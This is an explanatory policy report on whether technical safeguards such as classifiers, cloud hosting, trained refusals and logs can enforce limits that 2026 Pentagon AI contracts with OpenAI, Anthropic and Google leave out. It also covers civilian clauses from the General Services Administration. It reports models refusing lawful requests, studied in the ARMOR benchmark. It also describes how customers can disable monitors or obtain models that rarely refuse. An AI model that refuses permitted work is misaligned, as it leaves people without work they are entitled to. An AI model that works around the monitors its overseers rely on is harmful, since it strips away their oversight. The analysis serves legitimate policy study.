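# Can technical deployment design enforce limits that a contract declines to state?

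## What is the question, and why did it arise in 2026?

Companies that supply artificial intelligence (AI) models restrict what customers do with them both through the contract and through the design of the product. The two sets of restrictions usually match, but they differed in a February 2026 agreement between OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has styled itself the Department of War since September 2025. The contract allows the military to use OpenAI's models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes". But OpenAI also wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the post that made the terms public, that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the technical safeguards that a supplier runs around and inside a model.

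Suppose a military analyst sends an OpenAI model a lawful request that the Pentagon's contract permits, and the model refuses or a filter blocks its answer. Whether OpenAI has breached the contract is a legal question, but either way the analyst gets no answer. If a supplier can rely on its safeguards to work this way, it can sign a contract that permits all lawful uses and still prevent those it objects to. Otherwise, the safeguards may reassure the company's staff and the public, but they do not limit what the customer can do.

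Built-in restrictions in Claude, the model family made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, have stopped tasks for government users more than once, according to the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A trial court's ruling in a parallel case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), describes a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's purposes.

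It is harder to say how often models refuse lawful military requests. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Every question had a lawful answer, so every refusal counted as a failure. Refusals were rare but tended to occur on high-consequence questions, such as when troops may engage a target or how they must treat detainees. The result is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size, because most of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and answering questions about doctrine is very different from helping to plan a strike.

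### A promise and a barrier

A contract term is a promise that a court can enforce after the customer breaks it. The supplier must first find out about the breach, and can then seek money, a court order, or the end of the contract. In its post, OpenAI mentions only the last of these, writing that it could terminate the agreement if the government violated the terms.

An acceptable use policy is a supplier's list of uses that customers agree to avoid. Because customers accept it, it binds them as a contract term, though it is kept in a separate document. Suppliers can vary the list by customer. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's platform partners had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

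Limits set by one agreement can be overridden by another. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency of the US government, released a standard clause for AI contracts that takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, as the law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). An any-lawful-use clause has a similar effect more directly. It lets the customer use the product for every purpose the law allows, so the supplier can't prohibit lawful uses it objects to unless the parties write in an exception.

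A technical limit is a feature of the system that blocks or hinders a use, whatever the contract says. The supplier may train the model to refuse certain requests. It may run a classifier, a program that scores prompts or outputs and can flag or block them. Or it may keep the model on remote servers and rule out edge deployment, running the model on a device in the field such as a drone. Deployment design covers all these choices: where a model runs, who operates it, which model the customer gets and what surrounds it.

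A technical barrier acts before a use occurs, so the supplier doesn't need a court or proof that anyone broke a promise. Its weakness is that a filter works on the text of a request, without reference to the contract or the law behind it. Johns and colleagues found models that refused questions about weapons control, apparently because phrases like "hostile intent" set off safeguards against violence, even though the questions were about following the rules. A judge can ask what the customer was doing and why, but a filter can't, so it can block a use that the contract permits and miss one that the contract forbids.

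### Preventing, detecting and punishing a use

When a company says it "enforces" a limit, it may mean that the forbidden use would fail, that the company would notice it, or that the customer would be penalized later. A contract offers only the penalty. The threat of a penalty may deter customers, but it can be imposed only if somebody notices the breach.

Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, shows that a supplier may have few means of limiting use beyond the customer's promise. On the commercial product, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor records risk scores for prompts, but it cannot affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is deployed. The US District Court for the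 Northern District of California therefore described the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit".

Anthropic could not prevent a breach and had almost no visibility into how the customer used the system. News of a particular use can still spread through conversation. An Anthropic executive once asked a software vendor that supports the Pentagon about Claude's part in a military operation, and a senior Pentagon official later cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

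OpenAI says in its post that running its own classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, meaning the uses it says it will not allow. The classifiers are meant to detect violations. OpenAI has also decided not to supply models for edge devices, which is meant to prevent one use outright, since it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

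### From a memorandum to a lawsuit

In 2025 OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all agreed with the Pentagon to develop military prototypes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, and officials told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to drop the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

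The demand became general policy on 9 January 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). He reasoned that military AI is a race in which moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned models. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In the same passage he objected to "ideological" tuning that gets in the way of truthful answers, but he did not mention classifiers, hosting or refusals on safety grounds, which leaves room for OpenAI's arrangement.

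On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for a company to forbid lawful uses of AI (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The first was that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. The government may buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, at massive scale. The second was that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

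The Pentagon's case was about who makes military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Some critics of the Pentagon have a similar worry. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that private companies were gaining power over decisions in war that are properly obligations of the state, including the choice of guardrails.

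At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar its product from defence systems on security grounds, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger in the first threat and as a necessity in the second. Anthropic received new contract wording the night before the deadline, and a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it came with legal language that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will".

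At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. Anthropic promised to fight it in court and said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission.

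OpenAI signed its own agreement that same day and published its account on 28 February. It listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The first two closely match the limits over which Anthropic had just lost its government business. OpenAI wrote that it did not know why Anthropic had failed to get a deal, but it considered its own red lines "more enforceable" because of the cloud hosting, the safety stack and the security-cleared OpenAI staff working alongside the government. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone and said the memo did not reflect his considered views.

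The Pentagon's treatment of the two companies was odd. The internal memorandum that justified the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic had no technical means of doing either once the model was in place. OpenAI, which runs and updates its own classifiers around the model, seems to have kept much more power to interfere.

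The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March Amodei announced in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the company would sue. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 26 March (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). Courts have since split over designations under two different laws, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

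By May, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, that had agreed to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", so OpenAI was no longer a special case.

### Four combinations

A limit can sit in the contract, in the technology, in both or in neither.

| | Technology limits the use | Technology does not limit the use |
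|---|---|---|
| **Contract limits the use** | Commercial Claude: users accept a usage policy, and Anthropic's safeguards can step in against some harmful activity | Claude Gov: the policy forbids mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it |
| **Contract does not limit the use** | OpenAI's agreement: where the law allows an autonomous weapon, so does the contract, but OpenAI supplies no model to run on board | The January memorandum's aim: any lawful use, with a model that does whatever lawful task the user sets |

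The table simplifies OpenAI's position. Its contract contains language on weapons and surveillance, and the company announced further wording on domestic surveillance on 2 March. But much of the text refers back to existing law, and The Intercept concluded that the deal allows any use the government deems legal. The lower left cell fits best when a use is lawful, the company opposes it, and the contract does not prohibit it.

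### What it means for a limit to hold

A limit holds if it prevents a use the customer wants, or lets the supplier detect that use in time to act.

How much time a supplier has to enforce a limit depends on the use. A surveillance programme runs for months, so a supplier that discovers it in the second week can still stop most of it. Discovering an autonomous strike afterwards may support a lawsuit or a resignation, but it is too late to enforce the limit.

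The condition about what the customer wants is needed because a limit that nobody tries to exceed will look sound however weak it is. Anthropic, for example, said that its exceptions had never affected a mission, and OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the models for it. Both statements may well be true, but neither is evidence of what would happen if the Pentagon changed its mind.

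A limit can be enforced reliably and still be a bad one. A filter that stops a forbidden use may also stop a legitimate one at a bad moment, and the appeals court took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

A customer that wants a use the safeguard blocks also doesn't need the technical skill to defeat it, because the customer can ask for a product without the safeguard. A Pentagon contract document that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A Pentagon lawyer first confirmed the document as the executed contract, but the Pentagon now says the phrase appears in no active contract with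 OpenAI. In the released copy of the 27 February agreement, all the text under the matching heading is blacked out.

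## What do the published agreements say about limits and safeguards?

The full text of OpenAI's agreement is not public. Outsiders can read the clauses that OpenAI quoted in its post of 28 February, two sentences it added on 2 March, and a heavily redacted copy from The Intercept's lawsuit. These are enough to compare each red line with the contract wording behind it, which is weaker in most places.

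The opening clause permits every lawful use that fits operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The quoted clauses don't define these protocols or specify who establishes them. OpenAI might argue that its own safeguards count, but a Pentagon lawyer could just as easily take the phrase to mean the military's own procedures.

### Autonomous weapons

OpenAI's red line is that nobody may use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract says the system will not "independently direct" such weapons, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires a human to control a particular weapon, the clause does not stop the Pentagon from letting a model direct it. The Pentagon also writes Department policy, so it has some control over when the prohibition applies.

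The next sentence cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and calls for "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the military deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This condition governs how the Pentagon deploys such systems and presupposes that it may deploy them. The quoted text therefore does not by itself prohibit any autonomous weapon that existing rules allow.

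OpenAI relies on deployment design to enforce the rest of this red line. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, and that "the cloud deployment surface covered in our contract" does not permit this. The phrase suggests that the contract covers only cloud hosting. If so, the Pentagon would need a new or amended agreement before it could put an OpenAI model on a drone. The contract would then limit where the model runs, but not what the Pentagon does with it.

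### High-stakes decisions

The third red line rules out "high-stakes automated decisions", and OpenAI gives social credit systems as an example. The quoted contract clauses do not mention social credit. The corresponding clause covers only decisions "that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under existing law, regulation or policy. If a military office used a model to decide which of its contractors' employees should lose their security access, the clause would apply only if some rule already required a person to approve the decision.

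This red line also has the least technical protection. OpenAI explains in its post why its models could not run autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but not why they could not make automated decisions. Cloud hosting doesn't prevent such decisions, because software that scores people can run on a server. The remaining safeguards are the classifiers and the model's refusals, and both depend on recognising from the text of a request that nobody will review the answer.

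### Domestic surveillance

The surveillance terms that OpenAI published in February mostly listed laws that the Pentagon must obey anyway. They required the Pentagon's handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment (which forbids unreasonable searches), the main surveillance statutes, and Executive Order 12333 (which governs the intelligence agencies). The system could be used for domestic law enforcement only as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other law.

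One stronger-sounding sentence prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", with the qualifier "as consistent with these authorities". Any programme that follows the listed laws is constrained by them, so the sentence may have prohibited nothing beyond what those laws already prohibit.

The February terms therefore did not clearly cover the lawful practice that worried Amodei, in which the government buys commercial data about Americans and has a model assemble it. Legal and policy experts pointed out the same gap to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that after a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached the Pentagon about changing the contract. OpenAI published the new wording on 2 March.

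Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is the only place in the published terms that seems to forbid something the law may allow. It is also broader than OpenAI's red line in one respect, since it covers domestic surveillance in general, not only mass surveillance.

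The qualifications partly weaken the prohibition. The first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon could read the prohibition as covering only surveillance that is already illegal. The second sentence makes that reading harder to defend, because buying commercial data is often legal and the Pentagon has said the limit covers it.

The word "intentionally" is a bigger problem. An analyst might ask a model to trace a foreign suspect's contacts through a purchased set of phone locations, most of which belong to Americans. The model would then process the movements of thousands of people in the US, and the Pentagon could truthfully say it had not set out to watch them. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the caveat was "the get out of jail free card right there".

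OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. The two sentences that OpenAI quoted do not include this promise. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the promise was in the contract, because it would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence work such as that for the war with Iran. Carson based this on what the Pentagon would want, not on the contract's text, and he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

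The parties had not yet formally signed the March wording when Axios reported it, and the redacted copy from the lawsuit dates from 27 February, before the change. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), but he described the restrictions without any of the legal qualifications. The signed text may be stronger than the published clauses, but it seems more likely that Evans was summarising loosely.

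### Does the contract freeze the law?

Much of the contract refers to existing law and policy, so a change in either could change the limits. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to the current standards even if the rules are later relaxed.

The quoted clauses give little support for the idea that they fix the law at a particular version. Only the reference to the weapons directive includes a date that could do so, "25 January 2023", and it appears in the sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both many times. A lawyer would normally take "applicable" law to mean the law in force when somebody acts.

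OpenAI may have a freezing clause that it did not publish. Such a clause would protect against a future government loosening the rules, but it would not restrict uses that were already lawful in February 2026, which are the uses Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about.

### Where does "full discretion" come from?

OpenAI says that it retains "full discretion over our safety stack" and that it will run and update its own classifiers. Neither statement appears in the clauses it quoted as "the relevant language". The full contract may grant this control explicitly. If it doesn't mention it, OpenAI has discretion only because it operates the servers, and the Pentagon could argue that the broad permission in the opening clause takes priority.

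In the redacted copy, the 27 February amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which suggests that the parties put something about oversight in writing. The government blacked out the whole section, and the heading doesn't make clear who oversees whom. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, but the comparison is incomplete because it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

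The same amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. OpenAI's post presents these employees as a safeguard, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The Intercept describes their job under the clause as helping government staff set up and use the system. They might well notice a troubling use, but nothing made public gives them authority to stop it.

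Earlier in February, the Pentagon had asked for broader freedom, requesting "all lawful uses." In *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (2026), which covers OpenAI's separate deal to offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, Albergotti took this to mean that OpenAI could impose no restrictions of its own, whether for moral or technical reasons. On that reading, an any-lawful-use clause would rule out the safety stack as well as the usage policy, whereas OpenAI's later post depends on the opposite reading.

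### The document on "minimal refusal rates"

Version P00003 of OpenAI's contract, which expands the 2025 prototype deal, lists models with "minimal refusal rates" among the things OpenAI had to deliver. The phrase appears under the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The released pages do not specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind or how low a rate would count as minimal.

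Some evidence suggests that this was the agreed text. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version numbered P00003. The Pentagon's lawyer also confirmed the document at first.

The lawyer withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, an official in the Pentagon's research office, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full explanation, but then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, without saying when. Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI appears to have released the final version by early December 2026.

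The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. The Pentagon said that the phrase is in no "active" contract with OpenAI, which would still be true if the parties had signed a contract containing it on 6 February and replaced that contract on the 27th. OpenAI's denial also covers past contracts, because Evans said that the company "has never agreed" to language of this kind. Without the corrected document, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI ever agreed to such language. But by OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon did ask for a model that seldom refuses, only weeks before OpenAI presented its safety stack as the way to enforce the red lines.

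OpenAI could have accepted the phrase and kept control of its classifiers, because the phrase describes the model and a classifier is a separate program. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI engineer, read it more broadly, as a request for a model with "little or no safeguards". OpenAI rules out "guardrails off" models in its post, but a model with some guardrails can still refuse very little.

### Google's reported terms

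The technology news site The Information reported on 28 April 2026 that Google's agreement for classified networks allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". According to Reuters, which could not verify the report, the contract states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the US or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

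Google's "should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's surveillance clause, and lawyers often treat it as advice. The condition about human oversight may also apply to both halves of Google's sentence, in which case even mass surveillance of Americans would fit the stated intention if it had suitable human supervision. Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it explicitly includes target selection in autonomous weapons.

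Two other reported terms matter more for the safeguards. The agreement gives Google no right to control or veto lawful government operational decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* contrasted this with OpenAI's "full discretion". If a filter blocked a lawful request, Google would have to help change it if the government asked, while OpenAI, if its account is right, could leave the same filter in place.

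Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The spokesperson was stating a policy and did not say what Google could do if the Pentagon disagreed.

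The evidence for these terms is weaker than the coverage suggests. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* traced the "any lawful government purpose" wording to a single anonymous source, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* relied on the same report. Axios had its own source for the permission to make "all lawful use" of the models, but took the term about safety settings from The Information. The Pentagon's list of agreements, published in May, confirms that Google agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks but does not mention filters.

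### What is known about xAI

Very little is public about the classified agreement signed by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Next Web wrote that xAI signed "without apparent restrictions", which may mean only that nobody has reported any.

The prototype contracts that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025 are better documented, and they share much of their language. The Intercept found that all four companies agreed to the "iterative refinement" of their models for fields that include intelligence analysis and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told the outlet that this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they negotiated. The term "autonomous systems" is too vague to prove much, since it may refer to a supply truck or a network defence tool. But the contracts do show that the companies had agreed to adapt their models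 to military needs well before the 2026 dispute.

### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) addressed refusals more directly than any known military contract. On 6 March 2026, a week after the break with Anthropic, it published a draft clause for AI contracts titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

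The draft did not define "discretionary policy." The term would presumably cover a company's decision to stay out of surveillance work, but not a refusal that the law required. The ban also applied when the government bought through a reseller, because it covered the policies of the firm that made or ran the model and held the reseller responsible for that firm's compliance.

The next sentence limited the ban so that it did not require "retraining of the model or alteration of model weights", the numbers that store what a model has learned. A supplier can remove a filter, or the written instructions it gives a model before each conversation, without changing the weights, but a refusal learned in training is stored in them. The natural reading is that a supplier would have had to switch off the filters that enforced its own policies but could have left the trained refusals in place. The draft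 did not specify what should happen if a model without filters still refused a lawful request.

Agencies could also have negotiated exceptions, because a paragraph at the end allowed the parties to revise the licence terms, including the refusal ban, for an individual order. A supplier with enough bargaining power might have kept its filters that way.

Separate terms restricted what the supplier could see. GSA required "eyes off" handling of government data, so the supplier's staff could read prompts and answers only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and they had to record each occasion in a log the government could see. The protected data included logs and metadata as well as the text. The supplier could not use any of it to inform its "strategy, operations or other business decisions". These rules might still have allowed an automatic classifier,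 but an employee who wanted to read flagged prompts to check whether an agency was breaking a usage policy would have had trouble justifying it.

The industry objected strongly, and GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. The new draft removed the ban on refusals, as Wiley reported in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). It also removed the licence for any lawful purpose. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government could use a model under the revised draft only for the work defined in the contract. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* quotes a further restriction, which limits use to "commercially available features" and functions that the work requires. A supplier could argue that this gives the government the commercial product with its usual safeguards.

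GSA kept the restrictions on human access to data and added detail by listing technical and operational controls. So the June revision again let suppliers block a request, but made it no easier for them to find out what an agency was doing.

GSA announced the final version on 28 September, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a class deviation, a departure from the agency's usual purchasing rules that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts as well as new ones, as Will explained in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA also planned to include it in a November update of its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI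 Contract Clause*.

The refusal ban does not seem to have returned. Will's detailed account of the final clause doesn't mention it, although the formal rulemaking will reopen the wording to comment. A small part of the ban may remain in a sentence Will quotes that requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to design and configure a model "to respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". Read literally, this means suppliers must try not to refuse factual questions. GSA more likely meant it as a rule about accuracy, since it replaces the earlier "unbiased AI principles" and also covers objectivity and uncertainty.

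The final clause gives the government other ways to put pressure on a supplier. The government may run automated tests of a model for bias, safety and any "other factors" it chooses, which could include how often the model refuses. It may also suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. A contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens its guardrails or worsens its outputs. It does not have to report a stricter filter unless the filter also increases bias or harms performance or truthfulness.

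### Who may change the safeguards

The military agreements permit fairly similar uses. Based on the public evidence, they differ much more in who controls the safeguards.

| Agreement | Who may change the safeguards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, classified networks, February and March 2026 | OpenAI, at its "full discretion" | OpenAI's own description; any clause granting this is unpublished |
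| OpenAI, version P00003, February 2026 | OpenAI, but it would owe the Pentagon models that rarely refuse | Document released to The Intercept; OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was not the final version |
| Google, classified networks, April 2026 | Google, which must help adjust settings and filters when the government asks | Press report that Reuters could not verify |
| xAI, classified networks, 2026 | Unknown | No contract text released |
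| GSA draft, March 2026 | The supplier, but it could not refuse requests under its "discretionary policies"; no duty to retrain the model | Published draft, since replaced |
| GSA final clause, in effect since 19 October 2026 | The supplier, with notice to the government if it weakens them; the government may suspend use at any time | Will's account of the final text |

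## Which parts of a deployment can block or reveal a use?

A supplier can block or notice a request only at a point that the request passes through. Suppose an officer at a military headquarters logs in to an account, pastes a week of surveillance reports into a model, and asks it to rank the vehicles in them as possible targets. A network carries the request to a server, where a filter may check it before it reaches the model. Another filter may check the answer on its way back, and the system may keep a record for someone to read later.

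| Point of control | Information available there | Can it stop the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Account and network access | Who is asking and from where, but usually not what they ask | Yes, by shutting out a user or a whole organisation |
| Hosting | Traffic, computing load and storage, and the content too unless encryption or the contract keeps the host out | Yes, by shutting down the service |
| Input filter | The prompt, and perhaps the earlier conversation | Yes, if its operator has set it to block as well as score |
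| Model | The prompt, any attached documents and the supplier's standing instructions | Yes, by refusing |
| Output filter | The answer, often with the prompt | Yes, before the answer reaches the user |
| Logs | Whatever the operator chose to keep | No |
| Human reviewers | The records they have permission to open | Seldom in time, though they can act against later requests |

None of these points reveals what the officer does with the ranking. A commander might check every vehicle against other intelligence or order strikes straight from the list, and the request and the answer would look the same in either case.

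### Access and hosting

On a commercial service, the supplier issues the accounts, so it can suspend users or apply different filters to different accounts. Anthropic, for example, offers "reduced blocking classifiers" to security professionals who qualify for its Cyber Verification Program, so they may get answers to prompts that the filters would block for other users.

Government users often reach a model through systems that their agency or a contractor runs, so the customer can control access. After President Trump's order of 27 February, the Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked its staff from using Claude. The Department of Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks for everyone in the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Neither agency needed Anthropic's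 help to do this. A supplier can block access itself only for accounts that it manages.

Claude Gov and OpenAI's classified service both run on remote servers, but cloud hosting gave Anthropic no control because other organisations ran the platform. Anthropic's role ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. Scientific American reported that Claude first entered classified systems in late 2024, on a platform cleared up to "secret" and run by Palantir, a defence software company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traced Anthropic's head start at the Pentagon partly to a 2013 partnership between Amazon and the intelligence agencies, which led to classified material being stored in Amazon's cloud.

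In its post, OpenAI describes its arrangement as a cloud deployment "with a safety stack that we run". Who runs the safety stack matters more than whether the deployment is in the cloud. The post does not identify who owns or administers the servers. If the Pentagon or a contractor administers them, OpenAI's filters work only as long as that host keeps sending requests through them. If OpenAI administers them, it could also suspend the whole service, though that would block permitted uses along with prohibited ones.

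### Filters and the model

A classifier can score a prompt without doing anything about it. Claude Gov's monitor works this way, and Anthropic cannot even see the scores. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which the company filed in the D.C. Circuit case, goes further. Once Claude supports military operations through a partner's platform, Anthropic "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". (A probe is a small program that looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity.)

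The district court did not identify who can read the risk scores. If the Pentagon or its contractor can, the monitor may still help them catch an employee who misuses the system. Whoever runs the platform can presumably switch the monitor off, since Anthropic can't operate it.

OpenAI's classifiers would give the supplier more ability to block or reveal a use, because OpenAI controls them. But the company's post doesn't specify whether they would block the officer's request or only report it, or whether they check prompts, answers or both. A classifier that only reports would do little to prevent a strike an hour after the answer arrived. One that can block a forbidden use has to recognise it first, which is a separate difficulty.

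The model can also refuse requests, and its trained refusals remain in place wherever it is deployed. On Claude Gov, this seems to be Anthropic's only technical limit that can still stop a request after deployment. When the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in September, its majority stressed this kind of restriction, noting that Anthropic has blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains the model on a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom.

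The district court, ruling for Anthropic a month earlier, had stressed the company's lack of access after deployment. The two accounts of the technology are compatible because choices Anthropic made in training could still affect how Claude responded. The district court's phrase "purely contractual" applies to the usage policy and does not mean that Claude Gov would answer every request.

Anthropic also could not quietly adjust those choices later. It cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test the replacement with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. If a new model refused too many lawful requests, the Pentagon might find out during testing and keep the old one.

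This also changed what the government said it feared. On 17 March, Emil Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a further declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the "kill switch" and said the Pentagon still had a worry: "The model is unpredictable." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted that this opacity is common to AI models. Katsas later wrote the majority opinion. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court in October, and the D.C. Circuit case was still open in November.

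### Logs and the people who read them

Logs can reveal a pattern that a filter would miss if it checks each request separately. One request to summarise a person's movements may be part of an ordinary investigation, but 50,000 similar requests in a month suggest a surveillance programme. A military strike may take only one request, so it may leave no such pattern.

A log is only useful if it lasts long enough for someone to read it. A customer can require the supplier to delete prompts as soon as the model has answered. Filters would still work on each request, but nobody could review a month of requests. Terms such as the civilian "eyes off" rules can have a similar effect by preventing the supplier's staff from viewing records that do exist.

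Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a prompt about a classified operation is classified too, and most of a supplier's employees aren't allowed to read it. Even those with a security clearance can normally see only the material they need for their own work. An employee who notices a troubling use may be unable to describe it to the executives who would decide whether to end the contract, unless those executives are cleared for the same programme.

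Many classified networks are also isolated from the public internet. In an ordinary commercial deployment, a supplier can monitor its classifiers from its own offices and update them within hours. On an isolated network, alerts can't go straight to the supplier, and the network's owner must approve the transfer of any new classifier. OpenAI has not explained how it will update its classifiers under these conditions. The Pentagon may have given it a quick route, but a slow approval process would leave OpenAI running old versions of the classifiers it nominally controls.

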